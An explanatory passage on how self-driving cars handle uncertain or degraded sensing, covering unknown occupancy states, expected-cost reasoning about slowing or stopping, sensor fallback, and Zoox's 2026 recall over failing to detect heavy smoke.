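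The software needs an "unknown" state between "free" and "occupied" to handle missing and doubtful objects. A LiDAR beam that ends in fog 3 m from the car provides no measurement of the next 27 m. The software should record that space as unknown so that the planner can allow for someone who might appear from it. If the space is recorded as free because it contains no points, the planner may drive into it at full speed.

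The same state is useful for a detection behind glass. Deleting it would be dangerous if it is a real person, and accepting it at a score of 0.92 would make the car brake hard for a reflection. A comparison of costs shows why a third option helps. Let a collision cost 1,000 units and a needless emergency stop 1. Slowing down early costs 0.1 and prevents 95% of the collisions that would otherwise happen. If *p* is the probability that the person is real and in danger, the expected costs are

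$$C_{\text{continue}} = 1000p, \qquad C_{\text{slow}} = 0.1 + 50p, \qquad C_{\text{stop}} = 1 .$$

Slowing down has the lowest expected penalty when *p*, the probability that the detected object is real, is between about 0.01% and 1.8%. At 1%, the expected penalty is 0.6 for slowing down, 10 for continuing and 1 for stopping. At 92%, the car should stop at once, so an overconfident score causes an emergency stop even if the planner weighs the penalties perfectly. These penalties are invented, but any realistic set makes a collision far worse than a stop. The planner therefore can't ignore a detection just because it is probably a ghost, and it has to use *p* itself instead of rounding it to 0 or 1.

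### Falling back and stopping

A car with several kinds of sensor can continue on those that still work. In fog, it might rely mainly on radar. This makes sense only if the monitor has identified the faulty sensor and engineers have tested the car without it, because radar alone can't distinguish a person from that person's reflection in a wall. Radar's lower resolution may also require the car to drive more slowly. A car with only cameras doesn't have this option.

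If the remaining sensors aren't good enough, the car has left its operational design domain, the conditions its system is designed for. A supervised system hands control to the driver. A driverless car can turn off at the next exit, wait in a parking place or stop. An operator can also act earlier by keeping its vehicles away from an area with fog or a large fire.

A self-driving car that stops in its lane in fog may be safe from hazards ahead, but a human driver approaching from behind at 25 m/s with 30 m of visibility can't avoid it. Stopping at the edge of the road is better if the sensors still show where the edge is.

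In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company, Zoox, recalled all 105 vehicles running software that might not detect heavy smoke. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), on 20 June an empty robotaxi encountered smoke that hid an active fire scene with no traffic cones. It drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote employee, and emergency workers set out cones afterward. Zoox identified no injuries.

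By the time the car stopped, it was in the firefighters' way, so stopping was not enough. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026) lists a higher crash risk and obstruction of emergency workers as consequences of the defect. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that about a week before the recall became public, the agency's head complained in a letter to the industry of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with emergency services. In the same letter, quoted in Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxi may be confused by smoke*, he rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

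Zoox first strengthened its operational measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires, then released new software to the fleet on 15 July. The software "enhances existing capability" to detect smoke, so the old version already had some. Zoox left the report's field for the cause of the defect blank, so it is unclear whether the car failed to recognize the smoke, recognized it too late or chose the wrong response. The report also doesn't mention a learned error estimate.

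Zoox also found that it had experienced no other event of this kind. A single event doesn't give a failure rate without the number of times Zoox's cars had encountered heavy smoke. The recall report also contains no test results for the new software.

### The cost of needless stops

A car that stopped at every alarm would create new dangers. In March 2025, Zoox recalled earlier software that could brake hard unexpectedly when a motorcyclist approached quickly from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. Such braking can increase the risk of a crash, according to *Recall 25E019000* (2025), which also describes these triggers.

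Small false-alarm rates also add up across a fleet. Suppose cars stop only after three alarms in a row from the monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate, and false alarms are independent. Each car would stop needlessly about once in 28 hours of driving, so a fleet of 105 cars that each drive ten hours a day would make 38 needless stops a day. Needless stops would be much more frequent if false alarms repeated from frame to frame, as they tend to beside a wet hedge.

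Engineers can reduce the number of false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but the monitor will then miss more real degradation or detect it later. When NHTSA questioned Tesla about false braking, it asked for data on this trade-off, namely correct and false detections before and after each change.

A car can respond more strongly as evidence of degraded sensing builds. It can ease off the accelerator after the first alarm, brake gently after the second, and reserve an emergency stop for an obstacle it would otherwise hit. If the first alarm is false, easing off delays the car by a few seconds, and following traffic can easily adapt.
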